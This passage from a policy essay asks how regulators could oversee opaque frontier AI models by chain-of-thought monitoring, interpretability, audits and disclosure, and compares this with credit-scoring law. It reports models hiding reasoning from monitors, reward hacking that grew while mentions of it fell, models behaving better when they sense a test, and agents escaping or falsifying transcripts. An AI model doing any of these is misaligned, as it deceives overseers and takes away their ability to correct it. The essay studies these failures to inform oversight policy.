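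Monitoring models through their written reasoning now looks more fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control what their written reasoning revealed. By November, the findings in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues, were less reassuring. The researchers tracked two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. Better initial training and some design changes strengthened the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could strengthen the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they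 become more intelligent.

Released models already show this pattern. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning keeps becoming less useful for oversight, overseers will have to rely more on reading models' internal activity.

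Some methods of examining a model's internals already work for narrow purposes. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. The company built detectors that pick up the signal while the model is running.

### The case against

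These detectors fall far short of explaining the whole model, and the researchers best placed to do that no longer make it their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could test its solutions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

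Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

If a 2025 law had required developers to fully explain how their models work, they would have had to stop releasing models or submit explanations that sounded more complete than they were. Submitting such explanations would have been the "bait and switch" that Babic and Cohen describe. A law that prescribed a particular technique could also have required developers to keep using methods that leading researchers were about to abandon.

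Amodei did not propose such a law. He thought the field was too young to know what to require, and suggested that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. More recent proposals call for more specific disclosures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work and an indicator for each, so that readers can find the first condition that fails. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning, and how this changes as initial training improves.

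Developers could meet a disclosure duty of this kind now, but not a duty to understand their models to a required level. The main objection to relying on tests of behaviour instead is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. That is a good reason to give examiners access to a model's internal activity, even if neither they nor the developer can yet interpret most of it.

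### Where the comparison with credit fails

A lender can replace a black box with an interpretable model and, on FinRegLab's figures, lose about 0.018 of AUC. No interpretable model can write software or hold a conversation as a frontier model does, so a rule that allowed only interpretable models would ban frontier models altogether. Whether a good substitute exists depends on the task as much as on the model. If a bank used a frontier model to score loan applications, a regulator could reasonably ask why it had not used an interpretable one.

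The audience also differs. Dana needs a short letter she can understand and act on. A regulator can employ specialists, read confidential material and run the model, so length and trade secrets are smaller obstacles. But Dana has a personal reason to read her letter, and her right to it survived when the CFPB withdrew its guidance and reduced enforcement. A duty to explain only to a regulator achieves little if the regulator lacks the staff or the will to use the explanation. US bank supervisors have already left generative AI out of their new model-risk guidance, SR 26-2.

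Dana asks about a decision the bank has already made, while a regulator overseeing a frontier model mostly needs to know what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. An accurate explanation of one past output may be little help in predicting that.

The most important difference is that a frontier model's behaviour and its written reasoning come from the same network, so training that rewards or penalises one can alter the other. A scorecard does not change because an examiner dislikes the letter explaining a credit decision.

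Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes an accidental case of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
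| Hacking-related terms in its written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted hacking-related terms would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was growing. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

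The damage may depend on how much of the training is affected. OpenAI also accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and concluded that doing so was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence largely but not completely reassuring.

The faithfulness of a model's reasoning also depends on what the training rewards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's eventual output, whether or not the output is good. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Training can therefore make reasoning more faithful as well as less. A regulator who wants faithful explanations should avoid giving developers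 a reason to train away the incriminating ones. Fining developers whenever a model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, for example, would give them such a reason.

### Four designs for a rule

Lawmakers who want to regulate opaque models have four main options, and each means something different for a lender and a frontier developer.

| Design | For a lender | For a frontier developer | Main weakness for frontier models |
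|---|---|---|---|
| Required model form | Use an interpretable model | Build only interpretable models | Amounts to a ban |
| Required reasons | Give each refused applicant the principal reasons | Explain to a regulator how the model works or why it acted | Can reward accounts that merely look good |
| Targeted audits | Show results by group and the weights on a few variables | Submit to tests for specific dangers | The auditor must know what to look for |
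| Outcome duties | Justify or correct unequal approval rates | Answer for harm, or prove safety before release | Catastrophes are too rare to learn from |

Requiring models to be interpretable makes sense only for particular uses. A government could require it for lending decisions, where interpretable models are modestly less accurate, and still let the same bank use a frontier model for its software.

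A duty to give reasons works best where someone can check the reasons against the decision. A bank can check the reasons it gave Dana by changing her file and rerunning the decision, and a regulator could ask for similar evidence from a developer that explains its model's conduct. If the developer attributes a break-in to a badly worded instruction, it should be able to reword the instruction, run the model again many times and show that break-ins become rarer. This tests the explanation without rewarding the model for giving innocent-sounding reasons.

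Targeted audits are harder to apply to frontier models than their success on credit files suggests. For a credit model, the regulator can pick the few variables that best reveal minority status. Nobody has a comparable list for deception or for the ability to help someone build a weapon, so an auditor has to test for each danger she can think of and will miss the others. She also needs the model's original reasoning and internal activity, which developers often withhold from customers. Audits are still useful, because testing for known dangers is better than not testing for them, and there is no simple model to use instead.

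Outcome duties suit lending because a large bank makes thousands of decisions a month, enough to reveal a gap between groups quickly. Regulators have no comparable record for catastrophes. If five developers each operated for three years without one, those 15 years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 18% per developer, and a much smaller risk would still be unacceptable. Liability may make developers more careful beforehand, but a company cannot fully compensate people for a harm larger than its own value. Incident reports partly fill the gap in evidence, because escaped agents and falsified transcripts are far more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. But developers can report only what they notice, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while the monitor was off.
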